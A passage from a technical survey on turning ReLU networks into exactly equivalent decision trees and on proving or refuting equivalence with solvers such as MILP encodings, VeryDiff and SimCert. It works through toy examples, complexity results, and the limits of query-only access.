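Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass published an exact conversion for fully connected ReLU classifiers in 2020, along with an approximate one that needs less computation. Aytekin's *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022) extended the idea to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, and to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), Monke, Fresz and colleagues criticize earlier work for lacking a practical implementation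 or leaving gaps in the mathematics, such as omitting biases. Omitting biases matters because, without them, the toy network would compute ReLU(*s*) − 2 ReLU(*s*) = −*s*, which puts the whole square in class 0.

In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) wanted exact trees for a different purpose, to prove that a neural network controller reaches its goal. A controller takes the state of a machine as input and outputs an action. They convert it into a "soft decision tree", in which each node passes a weighted sum through the sigmoid function, which squeezes it into a number between 0 and 1, and then compares the result with 0.5. The result is above 0.5 exactly when the sum is positive, so despite the tree's name, each input follows a single path to a single action.

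Their algorithm splits a node only if linear programs show that some neuron can be active for some inputs reaching that node and inactive for others. Once no neuron can vary in this way, the algorithm splits on which output is highest, and it makes a leaf when only one output can be highest. The tree chooses the same action as the network on every real input, provided both break ties the same way.

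Chang and colleagues also bound the size of the tree. For *n* inputs, *m* outputs and hidden layers of width *w*ₗ, the number of nodes is

$$O\!\left(2^{m}\prod_{l}\frac{w_l^{\,n}}{n!}\right).$$

They describe this as polynomial in the network's width, which is right if the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers are fixed. But the number of inputs is in the exponent. With two hidden layers, doubling both widths multiplies the bound by 16 for a controller with two inputs and by 256 for one with four. With 54 inputs, the factor would be 2^108.

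The two test problems had few inputs. In MountainCar, the controller has to get a car with a weak engine out of a valley, using only the car's position and velocity. In CartPole, it has to move a cart to balance a pole, using four numbers. Every conversion took less than 60 seconds, though the CartPole trees grew faster as the networks got larger.

The trees made proofs easier. Verifying a controller over *T* time steps requires a formula containing *T* copies of it. Each copy of a network adds a variable for every hidden neuron, while a tree adds none because it tests only the input. For the smallest MountainCar controller, with one hidden neuron and a three-leaf tree, verification finished within 60,000 seconds for up to 38 steps with the network and up to 64 with the tree. A less precise method, which encloses the reachable states in boxes as it goes, was up to 21 times faster with the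 tree on MountainCar and up to twice as fast on CartPole.

Running the tree takes longer as the network gains layers, so Chang and colleagues suggest using the network to control the machine and the tree for the proof. This is a good use of exact equivalence because anything proved about the tree's actions also holds for the network's, and nobody needs to read the tree.

### RENTT

Monke and colleagues designed RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation) to make conversion practical for larger networks. It handles any activation function made of straight-line pieces, and a function with three pieces produces a three-way split. The same derivation applies to convolution, which can be written as a matrix multiplication. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small patch, becomes a set of pairwise comparisons, six for a patch of four pixels. A recurrent network needs a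 level of the tree for each neuron at each time step.

Smooth functions such as tanh don't fit this scheme. Approximating them with straight pieces makes the tree inexact, and each additional piece makes it larger. The tree stays exact if the only smooth function is in the last layer, because it can be applied to the leaf's formula. The published code handles only fully connected networks, so the results for convolutional and recurrent networks remain theoretical.

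RENTT saves most of its effort by building only the branches that examples in a dataset actually follow. Monke and colleagues compared it with the exact algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues on three small classification tasks and fitted growth curves to the measurements, with *x* as the number of hidden neurons:

| | RENTT | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Run time grows roughly as | *x*^1.3 to *x*^1.5 | *x*^18.9 to *x*^19.0 |
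| Memory grows roughly as | *x*^1.7 to *x*^1.9 | *x*^8.6 to *x*^8.7 |

Extrapolating to 10,000 hidden neurons, they estimate that RENTT would need 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 GB of memory. The dataset limits the size of these trees, because each example has one activation pattern and so adds at most one path. One of the three tasks uses the Iris data, which describe 150 flowers, so a tree built from them has at most 150 leaves however many neurons the network has. We should therefore expect slow growth, and it does not mean that complete trees are small.

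The trees vary greatly in size. For networks with hidden layers of 8 and 4 neurons, they had between 39 and 398 nodes. One of these networks had learned an almost perfectly linear function, 4*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 0.001*x*₃, but its tree still had 48 nodes. For a dataset of forest types with 581,012 examples, a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons became a tree with 7,638,684 nodes, about 13 per example. The network itself, with 54 input features and seven output classes, has only 5,831 weights and biases.

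#### Unseen patterns

RENTT builds only the branches that the data uses, so the equivalence claim covers only inputs whose patterns occurred in the data. For any other input, the tree lacks the needed branch and gives no answer. Monke and colleagues say that one could add the missing branch when needed, but this means keeping the original network. Another option is to remove only the impossible branches, as Chang and colleagues do, which takes more time and memory.

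Even so, such a tree covers much more than its examples. Suppose we build a RENTT tree for the toy network from the four corners of the square. At (0, 0) both neurons are off, at (1, 0) and (0, 1) only the first is on, and at (1, 1) both are on. These are the only possible patterns, so the tree matches the network on the entire square. The toy tree also fits all four corners, but it is wrong on 18.75% of the square. The RENTT tree does better because its tests and formulas come from the network's weights, and the points only determine which branches to build. If (1, 1) were missing, the RENTT tree would have no leaf for *s* > 1 and could not give an output at (0.9, 0.9).

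#### Feature importances

Monke and colleagues consider their trees too complex to understand, so they summarize them through feature importances. They distinguish a feature's effect, which is its coefficient in the leaf's formula, from its contribution, which is the coefficient times the feature's value. At (0.4, 0.4), the toy network's formula is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5. Each feature has an effect of 1 and a contribution of 0.4, and the contributions and the constant add up to the score of 0.3. At (0.6, 0.6), the formula is 1.5 − *x*₁ − *x*₂. Each feature has an effect of −1 and a contribution of −0.6, and the score is again 0.3.

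Both explanations are exact, but each describes only its own region. To describe the whole network, Monke and colleagues average the effects over the regions, weighting every region equally. This summary can mislead, even though the exact surrogate avoids the errors of a sampled one. The toy network's three regions have effects of 0, 1 and −1 for each feature, so the average is 0, as if neither feature mattered. Averaging the absolute contributions avoids this cancellation but loses the direction, so Monke and colleagues report the direction separately.

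Monke and colleagues use RENTT's importances as ground truth for judging LIME and two other popular methods, SHAP and BreakDown, which divide a prediction among the features by comparing it with the model's average prediction. Across the datasets not generated from a simple formula, the relative differences from RENTT's values ranged from about 150% to more than 10,000%. They conclude that the other methods fail to capture the true importances, which seems too strong. On a network that had learned the function |*x*|, SHAP and BreakDown matched RENTT except for a constant offset, because they start from the average prediction and RENTT starts from the constant in the leaf's formula. At least part of the gap therefore comes from a different definition of importance, and Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the term has several meanings.

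### Yes-or-no inputs

When every input is a yes-or-no answer, an exact surrogate can take a more convenient form, the binary decision diagram, which tests the inputs one at a time and ends at 0 or 1. Its branches may share parts. The diagram is ordered if every path tests the inputs in the same order. It is reduced if no two nodes begin identical subdiagrams and the two answers to each test lead to different nodes. For a fixed order, every Boolean function has exactly one reduced ordered diagram, called its canonical form.

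Checking equivalence then means compiling both models into diagrams with the same variable order and seeing whether the diagrams are identical. On the corners of the square, the toy network compiles to a diagram that tests *x*₁ and then, on each branch, *x*₂. The outcomes are 0, 1 on one branch and 1, 0 on the other. The toy tree compiles to the same diagram, because "at least 0.5" and "equal to 1" mean the same thing for an input that is 0 or 1.

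Schlüter and colleagues explain that this shortcut cannot be used for real-valued inputs. Tests such as *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 0.5 and *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1 depend on each other, and two networks almost never share the same tests. Forcing all tests into one order could make the structure's size doubly exponential in the number of neurons. Schlüter and colleagues therefore subtract structures instead of comparing them.

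#### Binarized networks

Binarized networks suit this approach well because their weights and neuron outputs can only be +1 or −1. If the inputs are coded the same way, a neuron outputs +1 when the number of inputs that match the signs of their weights reaches a threshold.

For a neuron that takes 20 yes-or-no answers and fires if at least 11 are yes, a full tree would have 2^20 leaves, just over a million. After the first few answers, only the number of yeses so far matters, so the diagram can merge every path with the same count and needs only 110 tests.

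Diagrams also let us count disagreements exactly. We combine the diagrams of the network and the surrogate into a third one that ends at 1 wherever they differ. We then work upwards from the ends, calculating the share of inputs that lead from each node to 1 as the average of the shares at its two children. The share at the root is the exact share of inputs on which the models disagree. For example, if a surrogate for the 20-answer neuron fires at 10 or more yes answers instead of 11 or more, the models differ only when exactly 10 answers are yes, which is the case for 184,756 of the 1,048,576 inputs, or 17.6%.

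The same pass can compute the disagreement under other distributions by using a weighted average instead of a plain one, as long as the answers are independent. If each answer is yes with probability 0.9, the two models differ on about 6 inputs in a million. Neither figure has sampling error, but someone still has to choose the distribution, and real features are rarely independent.

The diagram doesn't always stay compact. With several hidden neurons, it has to represent every neuron's count at once. For five neurons and 100 inputs, there are up to 51^5 combinations halfway through the inputs, or about 345 million. The order of the tests also matters. For example, suppose a function takes the answers to ten pairs of yes-or-no questions and outputs 1 if both answers in at least one pair are yes. Its diagram needs 20 nodes if the questions are tested pair by pair, but 2,046 if the first question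 of every pair is tested before any of the second ones. Finding a good order for a trained network can be hard, and some functions have no compact diagram in any order.

### Partial coverage

If the complete surrogate is too large, an exact surrogate can cover only some of the inputs and leave the rest to the network. RENTT's trees already do this when an input has a new activation pattern. Brassart and Simon also accept partial coverage, and report covering over 94% of decisions on their benchmarks.

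A surrogate that is exact on 94% of inputs and visibly gives no answer on the rest is much better than one with 94% fidelity. It avoids Rudin's problem of not knowing which explanations are wrong, because people receive no explanation in the remaining cases. The network still has to make those decisions, and someone has to explain them by other means. They may also be the cases that most need explaining. With RENTT, the uncovered inputs are by construction those whose activation patterns do not occur in the data.

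### Can anyone read an exact tree?

Schlüter and colleagues say that their structures are as accessible to people as decision trees. Monke and colleagues build essentially the same thing but say that theirs are too complex to understand, and they have the better case for all but very small networks.

The tree is hard to read because of its tests as well as its number of nodes. An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at each node, but the root here tests the first neuron's weighted sum, so it is as hard to read as that neuron. Single-feature tests would be easier to read, but no finite tree of them can reproduce a diagonal border such as *s* = 0.75. Thrun's box-shaped rules had the same limitation.

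A reader needs only one path through the tree to follow a single decision, but that path can be long. In the forest network, it can contain 96 tests, one per neuron, each with 54 coefficients and a threshold. That makes 5,280 numbers, almost as many as the 5,831 weights and biases in the whole network. Some tests will be implied by others and can be removed, but the remaining tests may still be far too long to serve as a reason for a decision.

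Pruning can shrink the surrogate when the network is more complicated than its behaviour. If the surrogate only has to give the predicted class, pruning can merge regions that differ only in their scores. Schlüter and colleagues expect that in tasks with many classes, looking at one class at a time will often give much smaller structures. But if the class boundary has thousands of flat pieces, an exact surrogate has to reproduce them all. Making it smaller means allowing small errors or covering fewer inputs.

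Restricting the domain to a region around one input is often more effective. Many neurons never switch within a small box, and only those that do can cause a split. If 10 of 96 neurons can switch, the tree has at most 1,024 leaves instead of 2^96. For the toy network, the box of radius 0.2 around (0, 0) needs no tests because the score is 0 throughout. The box around (1, 0) needs one test for the score and none for the class, which is always 1. The drawback, as with the sampled surrogates of Poyiadzi and colleagues, is that each tree covers only its own region, so people comparing two applicants may find that neither applicant's tree covers the other.

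Another option is to vary two features and hold the others fixed. Each test then becomes a line, or part of a line, on a two-dimensional plot. A single layer of 64 neurons cuts the plot into at most 2,081 pieces, far fewer than 2^64, and colouring the plot by class hides most of them. Since the MountainCar controller has only two inputs, Chang and colleagues could plot its entire behaviour this way, although the coloured regions became more intricate as the networks got deeper. A network with 54 features has 1,431 possible pairs, and each plot depends on the values chosen for the other 52 features.

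Those fixed values can reverse a feature's apparent effect, as slicing the toy network along *x*₁ alone shows. With *x*₂ fixed at 0, the score stays at 0 until *x*₁ reaches 0.5 and then rises, so increasing *x*₁ never lowers it. With *x*₂ fixed at 1, the score is 0.5 − *x*₁, so increasing *x*₁ always lowers it. Each slice is exact, but someone who sees only one will draw the wrong conclusion about *x*₁.

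## How does a solver prove or refute that a surrogate matches a network?

An exact tree built from a network's weights needs no further check, but it is usually too large to read. A small tree extracted from samples is readable but not guaranteed to match the network, so a solver has to prove the match afterwards. It does this by searching for a counterexample and showing that none exists.

### The query

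The query joins the two models at a shared input. For top-1 equivalence on a domain *D*, the solver looks for values that satisfy

$$x\in D,\qquad u=f(x),\qquad v=g(x),\qquad \operatorname{argmax}_i u_i\neq\operatorname{argmax}_i v_i .$$

If such values exist, *x* is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running both models on *x*. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no input in *D* gives the models different classes, which is the definition of top-1 equivalence. For epsilon-equivalence, the last constraint becomes ‖*u* − *v*‖ₚ ≥ ε.

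Both models must receive the same *x*. Otherwise the solver could give (0, 0) to the toy network and (1, 0) to an identical copy, and report a difference between them.

### Encoding a ReLU

Mixed-integer solvers accept linear constraints and variables that can only take whole values. A ReLU neuron outputs *y* = max(0, *z*), where *z* is its weighted sum including the bias, and this isn't linear. But suppose we know that *z* lies between *L* and *U* on the domain, with *L* negative and *U* positive. Then a binary variable *a* makes the neuron expressible:

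$$y\ge 0,\quad y\ge z,\quad y\le U a,\quad y\le z-L(1-a),\quad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

If *a* = 1, the second and fourth constraints force *y* = *z*, so the neuron is on. If *a* = 0, the first and third force *y* = 0, so it is off. In each case, the remaining constraints rule out the wrong choice of *a* for the sign of *z*.

The bounds can come from simple arithmetic. In the toy network, *s* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ ranges from 0 to 2, so the first neuron's sum lies between −0.5 and 1.5 and the second's between −1 and 1. If the bounds show that a neuron is always on or always off, it needs no binary variable. A neuron that can be either is unstable, and each unstable neuron can double the solver's work.

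The solver avoids most of this work by first letting *a* take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that it can solve quickly. Then *y* can lie anywhere between max(0, *z*) and the straight line that joins the neuron's outputs at *L* and *U*. This relaxed problem allows every real behaviour of the network and some impossible ones, so a proof about it also holds for the network, but a solution to it may be spurious.

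Suppose we want to prove that the toy network's score never exceeds 0.6. The relaxed maximum over the square is 0.75, at *s* = 1, which is too high to prove this, so the solver branches on the first neuron. The score can't exceed 0 when the neuron is off, or 0.5 when it is on. Both are below 0.6, so one split completes the proof. With *h* unstable neurons there could be 2^*h* branches, but good bounds let the solver rule out most of them early.

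MILPEquiv, a tool by Kleine Büning and colleagues, puts two whole networks and the equivalence property into one such problem. The networks can have different shapes. According to Teuber and colleagues (2021), the tool worked well on small cases, such as two digit-recognition networks that take 64 input pixels and have 84 ReLU neurons in total.

### One leaf at a time

A tree makes the query simpler because every input that reaches a given leaf gets the same class *c*. The leaf matches the network if the network scores *c* above every other class for all inputs in the leaf's region (allowing for the tie rule). Checking this against one rival class is an ordinary verification problem for a single network, which any network verifier can handle. A tree with 16 leaves and three classes produces 16 × 2 = 32 such problems, and separate computers can work on them at the same time.

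Thrun's test for a single rule was an early version of this check. It used intervals, which could confirm a rule but might fail to prove a true one. With the mixed-integer encoding, the solver can settle every case if it has enough time.

In the toy tree, the leaf where both inputs are below 0.5 assigns class 0, so the solver searches there for *x*₁ and *x*₂ with a score above 0.25. In that range *s* is below 1, so the second neuron is always off and only the first needs a binary variable. The solver can return (0.45, 0.45), where the score is 0.4. The network assigns this point class 1 and the tree assigns it class 0, so the claim that they are equivalent on the whole square is false.

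The other leaves fail too:

| Leaf | Tree's class | Unstable neuron | Possible counterexample | Network's score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs below 0.5 | 0 | First | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.4 |
| Only *x*₁ at least 0.5 | 1 | Second | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.2 |
| Only *x*₂ at least 0.5 | 1 | Second | (0.1, 0.6) | 0.2 |
| Both at least 0.5 | 0 | None | (0.55, 0.55) | 0.4 |

Both neurons are unstable on the whole square, but no leaf has more than one unstable neuron. Smaller leaves make each problem easier, so a tree with more leaves isn't necessarily harder to check.

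On the corner boxes of radius 0.2, the same procedure gives a proof. Near (0, 0), both neurons are off, so the score is 0 and can't exceed 0.25. Near (1, 1), both are on and the score is 1.5 − *s*, which is at most −0.1. Near (1, 0), the tree gives class 1, so the solver looks for a score of 0.25 or less. The second neuron is unstable there, but the relaxed minimum is 0.3, so the solver doesn't need to branch. The same holds near (0, 1) by symmetry. All four queries are unsatisfiable, which certifies the tree on this domain.

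"Below 0.5" and "above 0.25" are strict inequalities, but linear programs allow equality. Teuber and colleagues (2024) handle this in one of their proofs by adding a slack variable to every strict inequality and maximizing it. The strict inequalities have a solution exactly when the slack can be positive.

The path-enumeration method of Teuber and colleagues (2021) applies a similar idea to two networks. It pushes a set of inputs through the first network and splits the set wherever a neuron can switch on or off. It then pushes each piece through the second network and compares the two networks' outputs on that piece. If a tree replaces the first network, the pieces are the sets of inputs that reach each leaf.

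### Using counterexamples to repair the surrogate

A counterexample also shows where to change the surrogate. We can add it to the training data with the network's class as its label, refit the surrogate, and run the solver again. TREPAN also queries the network for new labels, but it samples the inputs instead of using a solver to find ones on which the current surrogate and the network disagree.

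*CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) uses a loop of this kind for quantization, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits. A genetic algorithm searches for a number of bits for each layer that keeps the total low and preserves the original class on all counterexamples found so far. A program verifier then compares the quantized copy with the original. If it finds a new counterexample, the genetic algorithm runs again with that one included. If not, the loop ends with a certified copy. The networks ranged from one with two neurons that sorted wheat grains into three varieties to ones with 300 ReLU neurons that gave collision-avoidance advice to unmanned aircraft.

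Such a loop must stop if it can propose only finitely many surrogates and never repeats one. CEG4N meets both conditions because it gives each layer between 2 and 52 bits and permanently excludes any candidate that produces a counterexample. Its loop ends either with a proof or with a counterexample to the candidate that uses 52 bits in every layer, and the second outcome counts as failure.

Vidal and Ferry describe the same scheme in the work of Emine and colleagues, who shrink a tree ensemble without changing its predictions. Their method gives each tree a new weight, aiming for a small sum, which in practice sets many weights to zero. For every input, the class predicted by the original ensemble must lead every other class by at least 1 in the new weighted vote. The method can't list a constraint for every input, so it starts with a few and adds one whenever it finds an input on which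 the two ensembles disagree. It must stop because the trees' tests divide the input space into finitely many cells, and all inputs in a cell produce the same constraints. If the original vote has no ties, a solution always exists, because the original weights, scaled up if necessary, satisfy every constraint.

Neither argument applies to a single-feature tree and a network with real-valued inputs. No finite tree of this kind can reproduce the toy network's diagonal borders. If the loop can place cuts anywhere and add leaves without limit, it will keep finding counterexamples closer and closer to the borders. The best tree whose leaves are the cells of a ten-by-ten grid disagrees with the network on 3.75% of the square. A fifty-by-fifty grid reduces this to 0.75% but needs 2,500 leaves.

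Allowing a tolerance guarantees that the loop stops. Suppose the claim is only that the classes agree wherever the network's score is more than 0.05 away from the threshold of 0.25. Then, within each cell of the ten-by-ten grid, all inputs covered by the claim have the same class. The first counterexample in a cell settles its label permanently, so the loop stops after at most 100 counterexamples. If the loop starts with the toy tree's labels, 18 cells are wrong. The point (0.45, 0.45) corrects one, and after 17 more corrections the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

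The result is a proof about a tree with up to 100 leaves, although merging neighbouring cells with the same label would shrink it. Limiting the tree to a dozen leaves may require a larger tolerance. The loop can't remove this trade-off between size and agreement, but it reveals it by failing whenever no tree of the permitted size satisfies the claim.

### How hard is the problem?

A counterexample is easy to check, but finding one may take an enormous search. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that can be checked quickly. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete.

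Teuber and colleagues (2021) proved that finding a violation of epsilon-equivalence between two ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Teuber and colleagues (2024) proved the same for top-1 equivalence. Proving either kind of equivalence means showing that no violation exists, so it is coNP-complete. Some equivalent networks may therefore have no short proof of equivalence, although every violation has a short proof.

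#### Why violations have short evidence

The evidence is an activation pattern for both networks, which records which neurons are on. Given the pattern, both networks are linear formulas, and a few linear programs can check whether any input with that pattern violates the claim. An earlier proof for single networks used the input itself as evidence and contained a subtle flaw, which Sälzer and Lange repaired by using the pattern instead.

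#### Why finding them is hard

The other half of the proof shows that anyone who could find violations quickly could also solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "*p* or not *q* or *r*", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute "not *q*" as 1 − *q*, and a clause with the values *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ as

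$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3).$$

This is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. The values of the *n* clauses add up to *n* exactly when the formula is satisfied.

Real-valued inputs would allow cheating. The clauses "*p* or *p* or *p*" and "not *p* or not *p* or not *p*" contradict each other, but at *p* = 0.5 the formula above gives 1 for both. The proof therefore adds the expression

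$$\varepsilon-p+\mathrm{ReLU}(2p-1)$$

for each input and requires it to be positive. For *p* between 0 and 1, this holds only within ε of 0 or 1. If ε is small enough, the inputs then behave like true and false.

The 2021 proof turns the question of whether any input satisfies the constraints into one about epsilon-equivalence. It compares a network with a second one that contains the same network and an encoding of the constraints. Their outputs are at least ε apart only if some input satisfies the constraints.

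Top-1 equivalence needs a different construction. The first network always outputs class 1. The second computes *d*, the largest amount by which the input violates any constraint, and outputs the scores *d* and −*d*. It ranks class 2 first only when *d* is negative, meaning the input strictly satisfies every constraint. The networks therefore differ on some input exactly when the constraints have such a solution.

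This construction also applies to readable surrogates. A network that always outputs class 1 matches a decision tree with a single leaf, so deciding whether a network matches even a one-leaf tree is coNP-complete. Simplifying the surrogate doesn't remove the worst case, because the difficulty comes from the network.

#### Trees and ensembles

Tree ensembles are equally hard to compare with a single tree. Vidal and Ferry mention the born-again trees of Vidal and Schiffer (2020), single trees that reproduce an ensemble faithfully. Checking such a tree is hard because a 3-SAT formula with *m* clauses can be encoded as an ensemble. The ensemble has a small tree for each clause, which votes 1 when the clause holds, and *m* − 1 trees that always vote 0. The majority is 1 only if all *m* clause trees vote 1, so the ensemble equals the tree "always 0" exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

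Two single trees are easy to compare. If each split tests one feature, each leaf is a box, and two boxes overlap if their ranges overlap in every feature. The trees match if every overlapping pair of leaves, one from each tree, has the same class. For trees with 16 and 100 leaves, that means checking at most 1,600 pairs. When two explainers produce different trees for the same network, this check can show that at least one tree is wrong without running a solver on the network, because the trees can't both match the network at a point where they disagree.

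Worst-case results don't predict how long a particular query will take. Vidal and Ferry cite experiments in which mixed-integer solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. But worst-case results do explain why a solver may run out of time, which leaves the claim open because the solver has found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

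### Bounding the difference directly

Most research on equivalence has compared two networks, one of which is usually a compressed copy of the other. Because the copy has nearly the same weights, differential verification can track the difference between corresponding neurons through the layers, instead of computing each network's output range and subtracting at the end.

Let *x* and *y* be the values that enter a layer in the two networks. If the layer's weights and biases are *W*₁ and *b*₁ in one network and *W*₂ and *b*₂ in the other, the difference after the weighted sums is

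$$W_1(x-y)+(W_1-W_2)\,y+(b_1-b_2).$$

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other two add the difference introduced by this layer. If the weights are similar and the earlier difference is small, the total stays small.

The toy networks *N* and *N*′ have identical hidden layers, so the difference after those layers is zero. Their output weights on the second neuron are −2 and −1.9, and that neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The exact range of *N* − *N*′ is therefore −0.1 to 0. Analysing the networks separately gives a much looser bound. *N* ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and *N*′ from −0.4 to 0.5, and from these exact ranges we can conclude only that the difference lies between −1 and 0.9.

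Teuber and colleagues (2024) built VeryDiff on this principle. It represents sets of values as zonotopes, which consist of a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. VeryDiff keeps one zonotope for each network and a third for their difference. It can compute the effect of a weighted sum on a zonotope exactly, but may have to approximate the effect of a ReLU. Each of two corresponding neurons can be on, off or unstable, which gives nine cases. VeryDiff handles six without further approximation and has to enlarge the difference zonotope in the other three. If the bound is too loose for a proof, VeryDiff halves the input region and tries again on each half.

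They compared VeryDiff with two general network verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Marabou, and with two equivalence checkers, MILPEquiv and NNEquiv (the path-enumeration tool from 2021). The first two benchmarks test epsilon-equivalence for pruned networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions (ACAS) or recognize handwritten digits (MNIST). The third tests top-1 equivalence on confident inputs for pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The last column gives the median speed-up over the queries that both tools solved.

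| Benchmark | Tool | Equivalence proved | Counterexamples found | VeryDiff's speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS | VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | |
| | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 15 |
| | Marabou | 110 | 109 | 141 |
| | NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 37 |
| | MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | 7,225 |
| MNIST | VeryDiff | 352 | 62 | |
| | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 110 | 517 |
| | Marabou | 10 | 24 | 184 |
| | NNEquiv | 0 | 103 | 13 |
| LHC | VeryDiff | 77 | not compared | |
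| | α,β-CROWN | 18 | not compared | 325 |

Teuber and colleagues warn that the figure of 517 may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time on MNIST refining its bounds. This problem doesn't affect the numbers of solved queries. In their tests, VeryDiff also proved about 15 times as many MNIST queries with the difference zonotope as without it.

VeryDiff found fewer counterexamples on MNIST than α,β-CROWN and even the older NNEquiv. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN did better because it attacks the networks, searching for bad inputs before attempting a proof. Someone who expects a surrogate to be wrong should probably start with such an attack. VeryDiff also can't guarantee an answer to every query, because halving the input region may never separate the cases it needs to separate.

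#### Where it doesn't help

For plain top-1 equivalence, tracking the difference made verification slower. As with *N* and *N*′ earlier, even a small difference in scores can change an input's class unless the input is far enough from the threshold.

This is why the method works again for confident inputs. Teuber and colleagues show that if the softmax confidence is at least δ, the top score leads every other score by at least

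$$\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

For δ = 0.9, the lead is about 2.2. If the solver can show that the two networks' leads differ by less than that, the second network must choose the same class. With two classes, only the confident inputs have a lead of at least 2.2, but with ten, so do some inputs on which the network is only 50% confident. The solver then has to prove slightly more than the claim requires, so the proof is still valid but may be harder to find.

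#### Why trees don't benefit

Differential verification needs corresponding neurons with similar weights. Layers of different widths can be matched by adding rows of zeros, but Teuber and colleagues note that the speed-up may shrink as the weights become less similar. A tree has no neurons to match, and its output is constant within each leaf, so the difference between the models varies there exactly as much as the network's output does. The sensible method for a tree is therefore to check each leaf with a general verifier such as α,β-CROWN, and VeryDiff's speed-ups are little help in predicting how long that will take.

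Path enumeration, by contrast, works for networks with different structures, but Teuber and colleagues (2021) found it weak on near-identical copies. In such copies, corresponding neurons switch at almost the same inputs, and splitting at both creates extremely thin regions on which ordinary linear-programming software becomes unreliable. Their tool therefore uses exact fractions to confirm that a region is empty before discarding it.

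### Proofs of weaker claims

When full equivalence is false or too hard to prove, a solver can still prove a weaker property. Baninajjar and colleagues try to prove local implication, the claim that one network is right whenever a second one is. Their method relaxes every unstable ReLU in both networks and never branches, so each pair of classes requires one linear program. The program finds a lower bound on how much more strongly the first network favours the correct class over a rival than the second does. The implication is proved if this bound is positive for every rival class, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the relaxation may have caused it.

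Analysing the networks jointly is provably never worse than analysing them separately. On the box used earlier to show that *N* implies *N*′, *N* scores between 0.2 and 0.5 and *N*′ between 0.23 and 0.5. These ranges alone would allow *N*′ to be as much as 0.27 lower than *N*, but *N*′ is never lower when both networks receive the same input.

Baninajjar and colleagues applied the method to pruned, quantized and distilled networks for images, epileptic seizures and irregular heartbeats. A distilled network is a small one trained to imitate a larger one. The proofs cover a small region around each recorded example. They also require knowing the correct class, which is reasonable for a labelled heartbeat but less so when someone wants an explanation of an unlabelled case.

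Another way to weaken the claim is to allow some disagreement. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, argue that rejecting a compressed network because of a few extremely rare inputs is wasteful. They require the two networks' outputs to be within ε of each other on at least a share γ of the region, much like the relaxed definition of Fan and colleagues. They call γ a confidence level, but it is a share of inputs, not the statistical confidence of a PAC guarantee, since the method uses no random sampling.

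SimCert first tracks the difference between the networks, as VeryDiff does, and encloses it between two linear functions of the input. It then bounds the probability that either function leaves the permitted range when the input is random. Earlier work used Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on a quantity's range. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also accounts for variance. Compression usually causes small errors on most inputs, so the variance is low and the bound is tighter.

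Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single input *x*, uniform between −1 and 1. The difference between the networks lies between 0.09*x* − 0.45 and 0.03*x* + 0.40, and ε is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that at least 13.9% of inputs are within the tolerance, and Bernstein's guarantees 23.6%. With only one input, the share that the linear functions prove can also be calculated exactly. The upper function never exceeds 0.5, and the lower one stays above −0.5 whenever *x* is greater than about −0.56, which is true of 77.8% of inputs. Bernstein's inequality is better than Hoeffding's here, but it still misses most of this agreement. Such inequalities are more useful with hundreds of inputs, where calculating the share exactly takes a lot of computation.

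To compare pruned networks, SimCert replaces the removed neurons with dummy neurons that always output zero. Li and colleagues tested it on collision-avoidance and image networks, and report that it certifies larger regions than earlier probabilistic methods. Like VeryDiff, it matches neurons between two networks, and a tree has no equivalent neurons to match.

For a tree, the leaf-by-leaf check can supply the same kind of guarantee if we add up the share of inputs in each leaf that passes. In the repaired toy tree with 100 equal cells, 70 cells match the network's class everywhere and 30 contain a border. This proves at least 70% agreement under the uniform distribution, although the true figure is 96.25%. The check also identifies the 30 cells where a reader should not rely on the tree. Splitting those cells further would raise the proven share but would also add leaves.

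## What can be certified when the network can only be queried?

Solvers and exact rewriting need the network's weights, and many people who want an explanation don't have them. A company may answer queries about individual inputs but keep the network on its own servers. Someone with only query access can still refute a surrogate by finding a counterexample, but proving that the surrogate agrees with the network is much harder.

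### Why finitely many queries can't prove equivalence

On a finite domain, we can query every input. We need four queries to check whether the toy tree matches the toy network on the corners of the square. If each input consists of 20 yes-or-no answers, we need 1,048,576 queries. Skipping even one leaves equivalence unproven, because the network could differ from the surrogate on that input.

On an infinite domain, some inputs always remain unqueried. Suppose we have queried the toy network *N* at a million points in the corner boxes of radius 0.2, where the tree matches it, but never within 0.001 of the point (0.1, 0.1). The following network would have given the same answers:

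$$N(x_1,x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(0.5-500\,|x_1-0.1|-500\,|x_2-0.1|\bigr).$$

Since |*t*| = ReLU(*t*) + ReLU(−*t*), this is an ordinary ReLU network with five extra neurons. They add a narrow spike that raises the score at (0.1, 0.1) from 0 to 0.5, so the network's class there changes to 1 while the tree still gives class 0. For any finite set of queries, we can make such a spike narrow enough to fit between them.

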